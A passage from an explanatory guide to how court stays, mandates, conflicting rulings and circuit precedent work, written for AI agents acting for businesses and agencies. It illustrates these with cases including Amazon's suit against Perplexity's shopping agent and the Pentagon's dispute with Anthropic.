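2. whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay;
3. whether a stay will substantially injure the other parties;
4. where the public interest lies.

When deciding whether to grant a stay, a court gives the most weight to the applicant's chance of winning the appeal and the irreparable harm the applicant would suffer without a stay. If the government opposes the stay, the court treats harm to the government and the public interest as one factor. A stay is at the court's discretion, so even an applicant that faces irreparable harm has no right to one.

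As the applicant in the payroll case, the Labor Department would argue that workers paid $16 for months might never see the other $2, since seasonal workers move on and back pay is hard to deliver. The company would answer that if it had to pay $18 and then won, it could not get the $2 back from those workers. The judges have to compare these harms as well as predict the outcome of the appeal, so their decision is weaker evidence about the wage rule than a ruling on the merits would be. In the Epstein order, for example, the appeals court refused the stay because merely starting a review would not irreparably harm the department involved, which leaves open whether the journalist who sued had any right to do so.

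A stay also does not make the underlying conduct lawful. Its effect depends on what the suspended order did. Thursday's stay took a permission away from the Louisiana company. A stay of the order about uniforms would instead free the Oregon company from the threat of contempt, but the wage statute would still apply, and workers could sue over deductions the company made while the stay lasted. An agent that recorded a stay simply as "allowed" would be wrong about the Louisiana company and would overlook the Oregon company's risk of being sued.

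### Administrative stays and partial stays

Judges often need a few days to study a request for a stay, and an administrative stay pauses the ruling in the meantime. Justice Barrett discussed the practice in a concurrence, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, in *United States v. Texas* (2024), a case about a Texas law that allowed state police to arrest people suspected of entering the country illegally. She wrote that an administrative stay is supposed to be short and usually does not reflect a view of the merits. She thought it unwise for the Supreme Court to review such a preliminary step, but she warned that a court could use one to put off applying the *Nken* factors for too long. She added that the challengers could return to the Supreme Court if the appeals court did not decide soon.

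The Texas law's status changed several times in three weeks. A district judge blocked it on 29 February 2024. The Fifth Circuit suspended the judge's order with an administrative stay but delayed that stay for a week. Justice Alito then put the Fifth Circuit's stay on hold with another administrative stay. On 19 March the Supreme Court let the Fifth Circuit's stay take effect, and the Texas law came into force. Late that night, a few hours later, a Fifth Circuit panel lifted the stay, and the law was blocked again. An agent that checked the law's status once a day might have missed the whole period in which it applied. Companies covered by the Corporate Transparency Act faced similar reversals over several days that December.

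Some administrative stays last for months. The one in the contempt inquiry dates from 12 December 2025 and was in effect at the argument more than nine months later. The panel's April ruling had replaced it, but it took effect again when the full court vacated that ruling. An agent therefore cannot assume that an administrative stay has lapsed because it is old, or that a later order has ended it permanently.

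A court can also suspend only part of an order, as the Supreme Court did with the birthright citizenship injunctions in *CASA*. Partial stays lead to disputes about which parts remain in force. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit suspended most of an injunction that had restarted refugee admissions, but kept it for certain refugees who already had approval and travel plans. The government said the exception covered about 160 people due to travel within two weeks, while the trial judge, Jamal Whitehead, said it covered about 12,000 and accused the Justice Department of "hallucinating new text" in the appeals court's order. An agent should check that any limit it is about to apply appears in the order. If the limit appears only in the principal's summary, the agent should ask before relying on it.

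### When an appeals decision takes effect

An appeals court's decision normally takes effect in the lower court when the appeals court issues its mandate, which can be weeks or months after it announces the decision. Under Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 41, the mandate is due seven days after the deadline for requesting a rehearing passes, or seven days after the court refuses one. The parties have 14 days to ask for a rehearing, or 45 days in a civil case that involves the federal government. If nobody asks, the mandate is due 21 days after the decision in a private dispute and 52 days after it in a case against a federal agency, unless the court changes the timetable.

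Suppose the Fifth Circuit upholds the Louisiana company's injunction on 1 June, and that Thursday's stay lasts until the mandate. The stay still suspends the injunction, so the lawful wage remains $18 until about 23 July. An agent that cut wages on the day of the decision, after reading headlines that the company had won, would underpay workers for more than seven weeks. The wording of the stay matters because a court can set a different end date.

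In real cases, the gap between a ruling and its taking effect can last months. On 1 June 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully in banning transgender troops, and that it could not expel the current service members who had sued. The government asked for a delay while it went to the Supreme Court. The panel refused, but put its ruling into effect only several months after issuing it, according to WPXI's *Divided appeals court blocks Pentagon from expelling several transgender troops*. Lawyers for the troops say the order covers 27 people. A Pentagon agent that handled discharges needed the June opinion to learn how the court read the law, and the later order to learn whom it could no longer discharge.

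A court can also eliminate the gap between its decision and its mandate. In October 2026 the full Fifth Circuit reversed three rulings in an immigration detention case and directed that its mandate issue immediately, according to RedState's *Not a National Game of Red Rover* (2026). An agent that counted forward 52 days from that decision would have wrongly treated the reversed rulings as still in force during that time.

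The various stays differ mainly in how long they last and how much they reveal about the dispute.

| Kind of stay | Normal end | What the court considered |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative stay | Ruling on the request for a longer stay | Usually only the need for time |
| Stay pending appeal | End of the appeal, often the mandate | The four *Nken* factors |
| Stay of the mandate | Supreme Court declines or decides the case | Whether the case raises a substantial question and there is good cause for delay |

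The table does not cover whether other judges must still follow a decision's reasoning while the decision is stayed, which is a question of precedent.

### The order against Perplexity's shopping agent

Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity over an AI agent's conduct went through most of these stages in six months. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon told Perplexity to stop, tried to block the assistant, and sued in November 2025. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 anti-hacking statute that carries civil and criminal liability, and on a similar California law.

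On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and from creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. It also required Perplexity to destroy the data its agents had collected. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, Chesney refused to stay the order for the whole appeal but delayed it for seven days so that Perplexity could go to the Ninth Circuit. The delay mattered most for the data, because deletion can't be undone if the order turns out to be wrong.

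| Date in 2026 | Status of the injunction | What Comet could do | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Issued, but delayed for a week | Shop on Amazon until the order took effect on 17 March | Whether the Ninth Circuit would step in |
| 16 March | Suspended by an administrative stay | Shop until the court ruled on a longer stay | The longer stay and the appeal |
| April to July | Still suspended | Shop during the appeal | Whether the trial judge had read the statutes correctly |
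| 4 August | Vacated by the Ninth Circuit | Shop without a pending injunction | Rehearing, and claims under other laws |
| 10 September | Still vacated, after the court refused Amazon's request | Shop as before | Supreme Court review, and the rest of the lawsuit |

The injunction never took effect, so Perplexity could not have been in contempt of it on any of these dates. An agent that had read only the 9 March headlines would have stopped shopping unnecessarily, a week before the injunction was due to take effect.

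News reports disagreed on how long the administrative stay would last. Digital Commerce 360 quotes the order as suspending the injunction "pending resolution of the motion for a stay pending appeal", so the court could have ended the stay within days by refusing the motion. But Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the injunction would remain on hold while the court considered the appeal, and MediaPost's *Court Temporarily Lifts Order Banning Perplexity From Amazon* reported that the stay would last until a decision on the merits. An agent that relied on either of the last two reports could have kept shopping after the stay ended.

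Accounts of the longer stay also differ. In May, Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) stated that the Ninth Circuit had stayed the injunction until the end of the appeal. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) attributes the whole delay to "administrative stays pending appeal". A Mealey's headline of 2 April, *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026), suggests a further stay around the end of March. All three accounts are consistent with the injunction never having applied, but they imply different end dates. An agent can settle such a point only by reading the docket, the court's own list of filings and orders, so it should do that and treat law firms' summaries as a guide to the docket.

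At the argument on 11 June, one judge worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Its decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon with the assistant's help. The assistant could not be the one gaining access either, because the statute "contemplates access by a person", according to the opinion as quoted by WSGR Data Advisor. The court also noted that any ambiguity in a statute with criminal penalties counts against liability, and that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary users to prosecution.

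The judges limited their ruling to access under the computer-fraud statutes. Amazon can still try to show that Perplexity broke a contract or committed a tort, a civil wrong such as interfering with someone else's property or contracts. WSGR Data Advisor also mentions intellectual property claims and the federal ban on circumventing technical protections. These claims could cover what Comet did between March and August, since a stay of an injunction gives no immunity from damages. A company whose agent runs on its own servers and connects directly to a shop's site could not safely rely on the decision, because the court's reasoning depended heavily on the route the data took.

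The reasoning also affects the florist in the earlier example, whose purchasing agent logs in to a retailer's website. If the user is the one who gains access, the user's agreement with the retailer matters more. The ruling on hacking law could give some reassurance to a florist whose agent worked like Comet, but the florist may still be breaking a contract if the retailer's terms forbid automated purchases.

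On 10 September the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request to reconsider, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The mandate would ordinarily follow a week later. A party normally has 90 days from such a refusal to petition the Supreme Court, so Amazon has until 9 December 2026 unless it gets an extension. The case has gone back to the trial court, where Amazon can pursue the lawsuit without an injunction.

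Because of the stays, no order in force required Comet to stop between 9 March and 4 August, even though a federal judge had found strong evidence that its conduct broke an anti-hacking law. This left unclear whether a law-following agent should have continued. An agent that considered only the risk of contempt would have done so, while one that gave weight to the judge's reading of the statute might have paused, turning down lawful purchases for five months.

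### Complying on condition that the order survives

A party that expects to win on appeal may try to obey an order while keeping the forbidden policy ready for use. The Department of Homeland Security did this in 2025 with disaster grants. Judge William Smith had blocked the department from requiring states to cooperate with immigration enforcement in order to receive billions of dollars in disaster relief. The department kept the immigration condition on some grants, but added that it would apply only if a higher court overrode the injunction. Smith called this "ham-handed" and found that the department was trying to bully the states, according to *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (Thanawala, 2026).

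The department could say that it was not enforcing the condition. But a state that took the money also had to accept the condition and plan for the possibility that it would take effect. The clause put immediate pressure on the states, which was much of what the injunction had protected them from.

A party can sometimes prepare for a reversal without disobeying the order. In *CASA* the Supreme Court expressly allowed agencies to develop guidance on the citizenship order before they could apply it. In its notice about farm wages, the Labor Department asks employers to keep workers' addresses in case they later owe the workers back pay. I think the useful test is whether the preparation already affects the people the order protects. If the Oregon company is under an order to stop deducting the cost of uniforms, its agent can keep an internal record of what the deductions would have been. The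 agent should not ask workers to sign a promise to repay that amount if the company wins its appeal. Some workers would sign out of fear for their jobs, and some might stop taking uniforms they needed.

The disaster-grant case is one of at least 31 lawsuits in which a district judge ruled, during the second Trump administration's first 15 months, that the administration was violating an order. Thanawala describes the Associated Press review of court records that produced this count, which covers lawsuits over policy changes and other government actions. The 31 are about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration. The count leaves out more than 250 instances of noncompliance that judges identified in individual immigration cases, and four lawsuits in which a judge criticised the government's response without clearly finding a violation.

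The figure therefore counts trial judges' findings, some of which did not last. In 15 of the 31 lawsuits, a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited the judge's efforts to correct or punish the violation, or did both. The administration backed down in about a third of the cases. Scholars and former judges told the reporters they could recall at most a few violations over the full terms of other recent presidents. The review did not count earlier administrations in the same way, so this comparison, though striking, is less exact than the count itself.

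Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, told the reporters that officials are "generally complying, appealing and winning". A White House spokeswoman said that the administration would continue to comply with "lawful court rulings". The successful appeals bear on whether the policies were legal and whether some judges had overreached, but they do not excuse disobedience before the appeal succeeded, because under *Walker* the party an order binds does not get to decide whether the order is lawful. An agency's AI agent told to follow "lawful" rulings would need that word removed or explained. Otherwise it might treat its own opinion, or its principal's, that a ruling is unlawful as if it were a stay.

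### Defaults in other countries

An agent that works in several countries cannot assume that the American default applies in all of them. Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure, formally objecting to an administrative act, or suing to have it annulled, usually suspends the act. A warehouse company that challenges an order to close a loading bay can therefore normally keep using the bay. The exceptions include taxes and other public charges, which remain payable, and urgent police measures, which apply at once. An authority can also order immediate enforcement if it gives written reasons, and the company can then ask a court to restore the suspension. These rules cover decisions by public authorities, so they do not entitle anyone to ignore a German court's injunction.

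The European Union has the opposite default rule. Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an action before the Court of Justice does not suspend the measure it challenges, so a company that sues over an EU regulation has to keep following it unless the Court orders a suspension. The company may have to do so even after winning in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, because a judgment that annuls a regulation takes effect only when the time for an appeal has run out or the appeal has failed. In the United States, by contrast, a district court's order vacating a regulation can take effect immediately.

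England's rule is close to the American one. An appeal does not suspend an order unless a court directs it. In *R (Majera) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), a tribunal had released a Rwandan man from immigration detention on bail, but its order left out a condition that the statute required. The Home Secretary treated the order as invalid and imposed different restrictions, including a ban on unpaid work. The UK Supreme Court held that the Home Secretary had to obey the tribunal's order until a court set it aside, even if the order was legally defective. The proper course was to go back to the tribunal or appeal. A government AI agent that noticed the missing condition should have reported it to a lawyer and continued to apply the tribunal's terms.

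## Deciding which court to follow when courts disagree

Two court rulings can seem to contradict each other even when everyone can comply with both. They may interpret different statutes, concern different government actions or bind different people. An agent should therefore list what each order requires, and of whom, and look for a way to comply with all of them. If there is one, the orders do not conflict, although the judges may still disagree about the law in ways that affect later cases.

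### Two rulings about Anthropic

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic led to such a pair of rulings in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

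On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. One of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an excluded company petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, according to Lawfare. CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that no other court can hear such a challenge. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in Washington and one in San Francisco.

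Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked the President's directive, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, and the designation under the older statute. The injunction did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to another supplier. The government appealed without seeking an emergency stay, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

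On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act, but the judges wrote in their *Order* (2026) that they did "not broach the merits at this time". They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, and refused the stay because they gave more weight to the military's choice of AI suppliers during an armed conflict. Associated Press' *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* nonetheless described the refusal as a different conclusion from another judge's "on the same issues". An agent that read the refusal as a finding that the designation was lawful would have drawn that conclusion five months too early.

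Lin entered final judgment for Anthropic on 27 August. She vacated the designation under the older statute and made her injunction permanent, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the 2018 Act.

The statutes define the risk differently. The older one, Section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage, maliciously alter or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that Anthropic's conduct did not meet this definition. The 2018 Act covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously alter it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's motive. He accepted that Lin could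 reasonably find no bad motive under the narrower statute, according to National Law Review (2026). The government had also told the D.C. Circuit in early September that the designations were "distinct agency actions", as quoted in MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

The wording of the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the Constitution entitled the company to a hearing beforehand. The majority in Washington found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that a chance to object afterwards was enough. The courts reviewed different measures but drew opposite conclusions from much the same events. Lin does not have to follow the D.C. Circuit, and it has no power to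 review her judgment. Both rulings can stand because officials can obey both orders.

### What a contractor's purchasing agent may do

Suppose a purchasing agent buys software for an engineering firm that works for the Pentagon, the Treasury and an airline. An engineer on each project asks for Claude.

| Project | California judgment | Washington ruling | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
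| Pentagon | Cancels the designation under the older statute | Leaves the exclusion under the 2018 Act in force | Keep Claude out of the project |
| Treasury | Stops the Treasury from carrying out the President's directive | Does not apply | Buy Claude unless the contract forbids it |
| Airline | Cancels Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic | Does not apply | Buy Claude |

These answers were the same in mid-April. The preliminary injunction protected the Treasury and airline projects, and the D.C. Circuit noted that the department had not barred contractors from using Claude in work for others. The agent had no reason to change any of the three purchases because of headlines about Anthropic winning in August and losing in September.

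Some purchases are harder to classify. The exclusion applies to individual firms through a standard contract clause, which forbids using an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". The National Law Review raises the question of whether this covers an accounting tool that only indirectly supports the Pentagon project, or a firm-wide program with Claude built in. No court has ruled on this, so the agent should list such tools and ask the firm's contracts lawyer about them. It should not confirm to the Pentagon that the firm has stopped using Claude until someone has checked the list.

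Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent raises a serious objection to the majority's reading. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only similar conduct, done to subvert or deceive. Anthropic had told the department about its restrictions and put them in its contracts. She warned that the majority's reading could force a contractor to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated", according to MeriTalk. The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 although the older statute already said "adversary", but that phrase describes who may create a risk, and Henderson's objection was about what conduct creates one.

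A dissent does not change what the agent may buy, but it can make further review more likely. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had stretched a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors", according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Even if the full court agrees to rehear the case and vacates the panel's decision, the agent should keep Claude out of the Pentagon project, because the exclusion comes from the department's determination, which remains in force until a court suspends or cancels it.

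The agent also has to watch the other case, because a Ninth Circuit stay of Lin's final judgment could revive the bans it blocks. The government had 60 days to appeal that judgment, until 26 October. As in the Perplexity case, the agent should not rely on summaries. For example, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes Henderson as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the opposite of her view.

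### The mifepristone orders of April 2023

Orders that really conflict are much rarer. On 7 April 2023, two federal judges ruled on mifepristone, a drug used in medication abortions. In Texas, Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk suspended the Food and Drug Administration's 2000 approval of the drug. His order applied nationwide, but he delayed it for seven days to give the government time to appeal. In Washington State, Judge Thomas Rice ordered the agency not to change the drug's availability in the 17 states and the District of Columbia that had sued there.

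Once the delay ended, mifepristone would have had no approval anywhere, but Rice had ordered the agency to keep it available in 17 states. The government asked him what to do. On 13 April he replied that his order applied whatever the courts in Texas decided.

The Fifth Circuit had narrowed the Texas order the day before. It restored the drug's original approval but left several later changes suspended, including those that let patients use it up to ten weeks into pregnancy and receive it by post. Rice's order protected the rules then in force, including these changes, so the two orders still conflicted, but only over the changes.

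Justice Alito put the Texas order on hold with an administrative stay on 14 April. A week later the Supreme Court suspended the whole order until the appeals were over. It left the Washington injunction in place, so the agency had only one order to obey. The justices did not decide which judge had read the law correctly.

Alito dissented and doubted that the orders had ever conflicted. The Texas order suspended an approval but did not tell the agency to do anything, so the agency might have accepted the suspension and taken no action against sellers in the 17 states. This would have helped the manufacturer much less, since selling an unapproved drug is an offence even if the regulator chooses not to enforce the law. Alito also argued that the government should not benefit from a conflict it had made no effort to remove, since it had not appealed Rice's order.

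In August 2023 the Fifth Circuit again found that some of the agency's later changes were probably unlawful, but its decision had no practical effect while the Supreme Court's stay lasted. In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the doctors and medical groups behind the Texas case had no standing, meaning that the agency's actions had not harmed them in a way that allowed them to sue. Missouri, Kansas and Idaho continued the case, which Kacsmaryk transferred to Missouri in 2025. Louisiana filed its own suit that year.

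Both judges had authority over the agency, and the collateral bar rule would have applied to either order, so an AI agent at the regulator could not have resolved the conflict by choosing the better-reasoned opinion. The agent should have left the drug's status unchanged during the seven-day delay and told the lawyers at once that the agency could not carry out both orders. The lawyers could then have informed each judge of the other's order and sought a stay. Inability to comply is a defence to civil contempt, but it is harder to establish for a party that made no effort to resolve the problem.

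*CASA* has made such conflicts less likely, but they can still arise under the Administrative Procedure Act, which was the basis for the Texas judge's ruling and which *CASA* did not rule on.

### Why precedent depends on the region

Courts disagree much more often about what the law means than about what a particular party must do. When they disagree about what the law means, an agent has to work out which court's interpretation would govern a lawsuit against its principal.

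A published opinion of the Fifth Circuit binds the federal trial judges whose decisions that court reviews. A judge in Oregon may find the opinion persuasive or ignore it. District judges do not bind each other, because they do not review each other's work. In *Camreta v. Greene* (2011), the Supreme Court noted that a district judge's ruling does not bind even the same judge in a different case. State courts have to follow the Supreme Court on federal law, but most do not consider themselves bound by the federal court of appeals for their region.

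The U.S. Tax Court shows how a national court can handle conflicts between courts of appeals. It hears disputes between taxpayers and the Internal Revenue Service from all over the country, and its decisions can be appealed to the court of appeals for the region where the taxpayer lives or, for a company, has its main office. The Tax Court used to apply its own view of the law everywhere, even after a court of appeals had rejected it. Since *Golsen v. Commissioner* (1970), it has followed the court of appeals that would hear the appeal when that court has already decided the exact point. Otherwise it applies its own view.

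The Golsen rule avoids decisions that are certain to be reversed, but it can lead the Tax Court to decide similar cases differently. Doehring and Puckett were shareholders in the same lending company, and the court decided their cases in 1974. Puckett won because any appeal would go to the Fifth Circuit, which had already sided with taxpayers on the point. Doehring lived in a circuit that had not ruled on it, and he lost.

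An AI agent that prepares tax returns could adopt the same method. It would find the court of appeals that covers the client's home, apply any decision by that court that settles the exact point, and otherwise use the Tax Court's view. It should check the address again if the client moves, because the court of appeals depends on where the client lives when filing a petition with the Tax Court, which may be years after the tax year.

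### Agencies that keep to their own view

A federal agency that loses in one court of appeals often continues to apply its own interpretation elsewhere, a practice called nonacquiescence. If the Fifth Circuit rejected the $18 wage rule in a case about one company, the Labor Department could still enforce the rule in Oregon. The Supreme Court supported this freedom in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984). It reasoned that if a single loss bound the government everywhere, the first court to decide a question would settle it nationwide, and the justices would lose the benefit of seeing several courts consider it.

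Ignoring a court's decisions is much more controversial when an agency does it inside that court's own region. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration ended disability benefits for hundreds of thousands of people. The Ninth Circuit had held that the agency needed evidence that a person's condition had improved, but the agency refused to apply those decisions to other claimants, even in the circuit's own states. People there could win their benefits back if they could afford to go to court, but those who accepted the agency's decision lost them.

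Samuel Estreicher and Richard Revesz, in *Nonacquiescence by Federal Administrative Agencies* (1989), defended a limited version of the practice. They argued that an agency responsible for a uniform national policy may keep to its own view within a circuit for a time, if that view is defensible and the agency is actively trying to get the courts to accept it. Matthew Diller and Nancy Morawetz replied in 1990 that this undermines the rule of law, because an agency's duty to follow the law should not depend on whether the person it is dealing with can sue. Estreicher and Revesz answered that if an agency had to give way at once in every circuit, it would have to run its national programme differently in different regions, often before the legal question was settled.

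Diller and Morawetz have the stronger case where people depend on the money and few appeal, as with disability benefits. The Social Security Administration later changed its practice. When it finds that a court of appeals has read the law differently, it now publishes an "acquiescence ruling" and applies the court's reading to claimants in that circuit. An AI agent deciding claims for the agency should therefore look up the claimant's state before applying the national manual. If officials want the agent to disregard the circuit's decisions, they should put the instruction in writing and explain how they are trying to get the decisions overturned.

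A private company's agent has to expect nonacquiescence from regulators. A favourable opinion from the company's own circuit gives it a very good defence if the case stays in that circuit, but does not guarantee that the regulator will leave it alone. Some agencies' decisions can be reviewed by more than one court of appeals. An employer that loses before the National Labor Relations Board, for instance, can seek review in the circuit where the dispute arose, a circuit where it does business, or the D.C. Circuit, so the board may not know which circuit's precedent will apply when it decides a case.

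### One firm in two circuits that disagree

Suppose the wage dispute ends in a circuit split. The Fifth Circuit holds in a final, published opinion that the $18 rule is unlawful, and the Ninth Circuit upholds it. A firm based in Louisiana has 100 seasonal workers there and 100 in Oregon. Each works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks.

The firm's payroll agent could apply a separate rule in each region, paying $16 an hour in Louisiana and $18 in Oregon. Or it could apply the stricter rule everywhere and pay all 200 workers $18. The second option costs an extra $2 an hour for 48,000 hours of work in Louisiana, or $96,000 a season.

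Separate rules fit the firm's request for the lowest lawful wage, but the firm may owe the unpaid wages later if the Supreme Court upholds the rule. Suppose the wage statute adds damages equal to those wages, making the total $192,000, and does not protect employers that relied on the Fifth Circuit. Paying $16 would then be cheaper on average only if the chance of owing that total was below one in two. An agent may offer its principal this calculation for Louisiana because the courts there currently treat $16 as lawful. It may not use the same calculation to pay $16 in Oregon, because it would then be deciding whether the expected savings justified breaking the law.

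Which precedent applies can depend on where a worker sues as well as where they work. Workers can usually sue a company where it has its headquarters. If the firm were based in Portland, Oregon, its Louisiana workers could sue there, and the judge would follow the Ninth Circuit. Moving the case to Louisiana might help the firm, because a federal court that receives a transferred case normally applies its own circuit's reading of federal law, an approach the D.C. Circuit adopted in *In re Korean Air Lines Disaster* (1987). But the firm could not count on getting a transfer. The agent should therefore record every court where each worker could sue, and pay $16 only if none of those courts is likely to require $18. For a firm based in Portland, that probably means paying $18 everywhere.

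An agent that applies separate rules also needs more information. If a worker spends Monday to Wednesday in Louisiana and the rest of the week in Oregon, the agent has to know which hours were worked in each state. A firm with warehouses in ten circuits would have to follow ten sets of decisions, and some of those circuits would not have addressed the question.

The strict rule is simpler, but it works here only because an employer may always pay more than the minimum. Suppose one circuit held that employers must give a union each worker's home address, and another held that privacy law forbids sharing the addresses. No single practice would satisfy both courts, so the agent would have to follow each court's rule within that court's circuit.

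The agent should not assume that the Supreme Court will soon resolve the conflict. There is no official count of circuit splits, and estimates depend on whether researchers include disagreements that the judges do not acknowledge. In *Legal Uniformity in American Courts* (2019), Deborah Beim and Kelly Rader tracked splits that arose between 2005 and 2013 and found that the Supreme Court resolved about a third of them, mostly within three years or so. A firm that sets up separate wages should therefore be prepared to keep them for many seasons.

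### Opinions that are not yet final

An appeals court's reasoning can bind trial judges before its decision takes effect between the parties. In May 2017 the Ninth Circuit held that courts could not shackle defendants at pretrial hearings without a specific reason. The government obtained a stay of the mandate while it sought Supreme Court review. A trial judge in Arizona then refused to apply the decision to another defendant, Zermeno-Gomez, because the mandate had not issued.

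The Ninth Circuit ordered the judge to apply its shackling decision. It held in *In re Zermeno-Gomez* (2017) that a published opinion is binding from the day the court issues it, and that a stay of the mandate only delays the judgment in that case. The Eleventh Circuit's internal procedures contain the same rule. In May 2018 the Supreme Court vacated the shackling decision because the original defendants' cases had ended, so the opinion stopped being binding. By then, trial judges in nine western states had been obliged to follow it for almost a year.

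This can leave someone who wasn't part of a lawsuit better off than the party that won it. In the earlier example, the Fifth Circuit upheld the Louisiana company's injunction on 1 June, but a stay suspended that injunction until the mandate issued about 23 July. If the Fifth Circuit treats its opinions as the Ninth does, another Louisiana employer that the Labor Department sued in June could immediately rely on the reasoning, while the company that won the case would still lack the protection of its injunction.

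When a court stays an injunction, the opinion behind it normally remains precedent. The Ninth Circuit held in *Yong v. INS* (2000) that trial judges may not delay applying one of its decisions because the Supreme Court might reverse it. The agent therefore has reason to record the status of the order and the opinion separately.

Once a higher court vacates a judgment, the opinion behind it no longer binds anyone, though a judge may still find it persuasive. In the Fifth Circuit, an order granting a rehearing by the full court automatically vacates the panel's opinion unless the court directs otherwise. A payroll agent relying on a panel's opinion about the wage rule would have to stop treating it as binding on the day of the order, perhaps a year before the full court decided the case.

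### Interim orders from the Supreme Court

Emergency orders from the Supreme Court are harder to classify because they often contain little reasoning. They can still affect how similar cases are decided, as *Trump v. Boyle* shows. In May 2025 the Court let the President keep two officials of independent agencies out of office while their lawsuits continued. On 13 June a judge in Maryland nevertheless reinstated three members whom the President had removed from another independent agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The Supreme Court stayed that ruling on 23 July because the case was too similar to the earlier one to be decided differently.

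The May order had made this result easy to predict, but the Maryland judge's order still bound the government from 13 June to 23 July. During that time, an AI agent controlling access to the commission's systems would have had to let the three commissioners in. An interim order in one case gives a party reason to ask for a stay in another, but the party still has to obtain that stay.

*National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, decided in August 2025, was less predictable. In April the Supreme Court had let the Education Department stop paying certain teacher-training grants because the challengers had probably sued in the wrong court. In June Judge William Young in Massachusetts ordered the National Institutes of Health to restore cancelled research grants because he concluded that the April order did not control the case. The Court disagreed by five votes to four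 and stayed that part of his ruling. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote that lower-court judges are "never free to defy" the Court's decisions. Young apologised from the bench and said he had not understood the April order to be binding precedent.

Gorsuch's rebuke seems too harsh. Young misread the Supreme Court's April order, but four of the nine justices, including Chief Justice Roberts, read it the same way and would have left his ruling in place. In September Judge Allison Burroughs, ruling on research grants to Harvard, said the Court's emergency orders on the subject were not "models of clarity". Experienced judges disagree about how far such orders reach, so an AI agent should not be confident in its own reading.

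A dispute over Venezuelan immigrants shows that even two interim orders from the Supreme Court do not settle the law. In 2025 the Homeland Security Department ended the temporary protection that had let hundreds of thousands of Venezuelans live and work in the United States. The Supreme Court stayed a trial judge's ruling against the department in May, and stayed his final judgment in October because the arguments and the competing harms had barely changed. The Ninth Circuit nonetheless held in January 2026 that the department had acted unlawfully. The October stay remained in effect, so immigrants who had lost the protection did not get it back when they won the appeal.

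Trial judges have continued to use the Ninth Circuit's decision. In her August 2026 judgment for Anthropic, Lin quoted one Ninth Circuit judge's separate opinion in that case to support her finding that the Pentagon's stated reasons were a pretext. An employer's AI agent checking whether a Venezuelan applicant could work would have needed the Supreme Court's stay to determine the applicant's current status. A lawyer's research agent preparing a challenge to a different immigration decision in California would also have needed the Ninth Circuit's opinion, and would have had to tell the lawyer that the Supreme Court had twice allowed the policy to continue.

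## Working out who is liable if a ruling is later reversed

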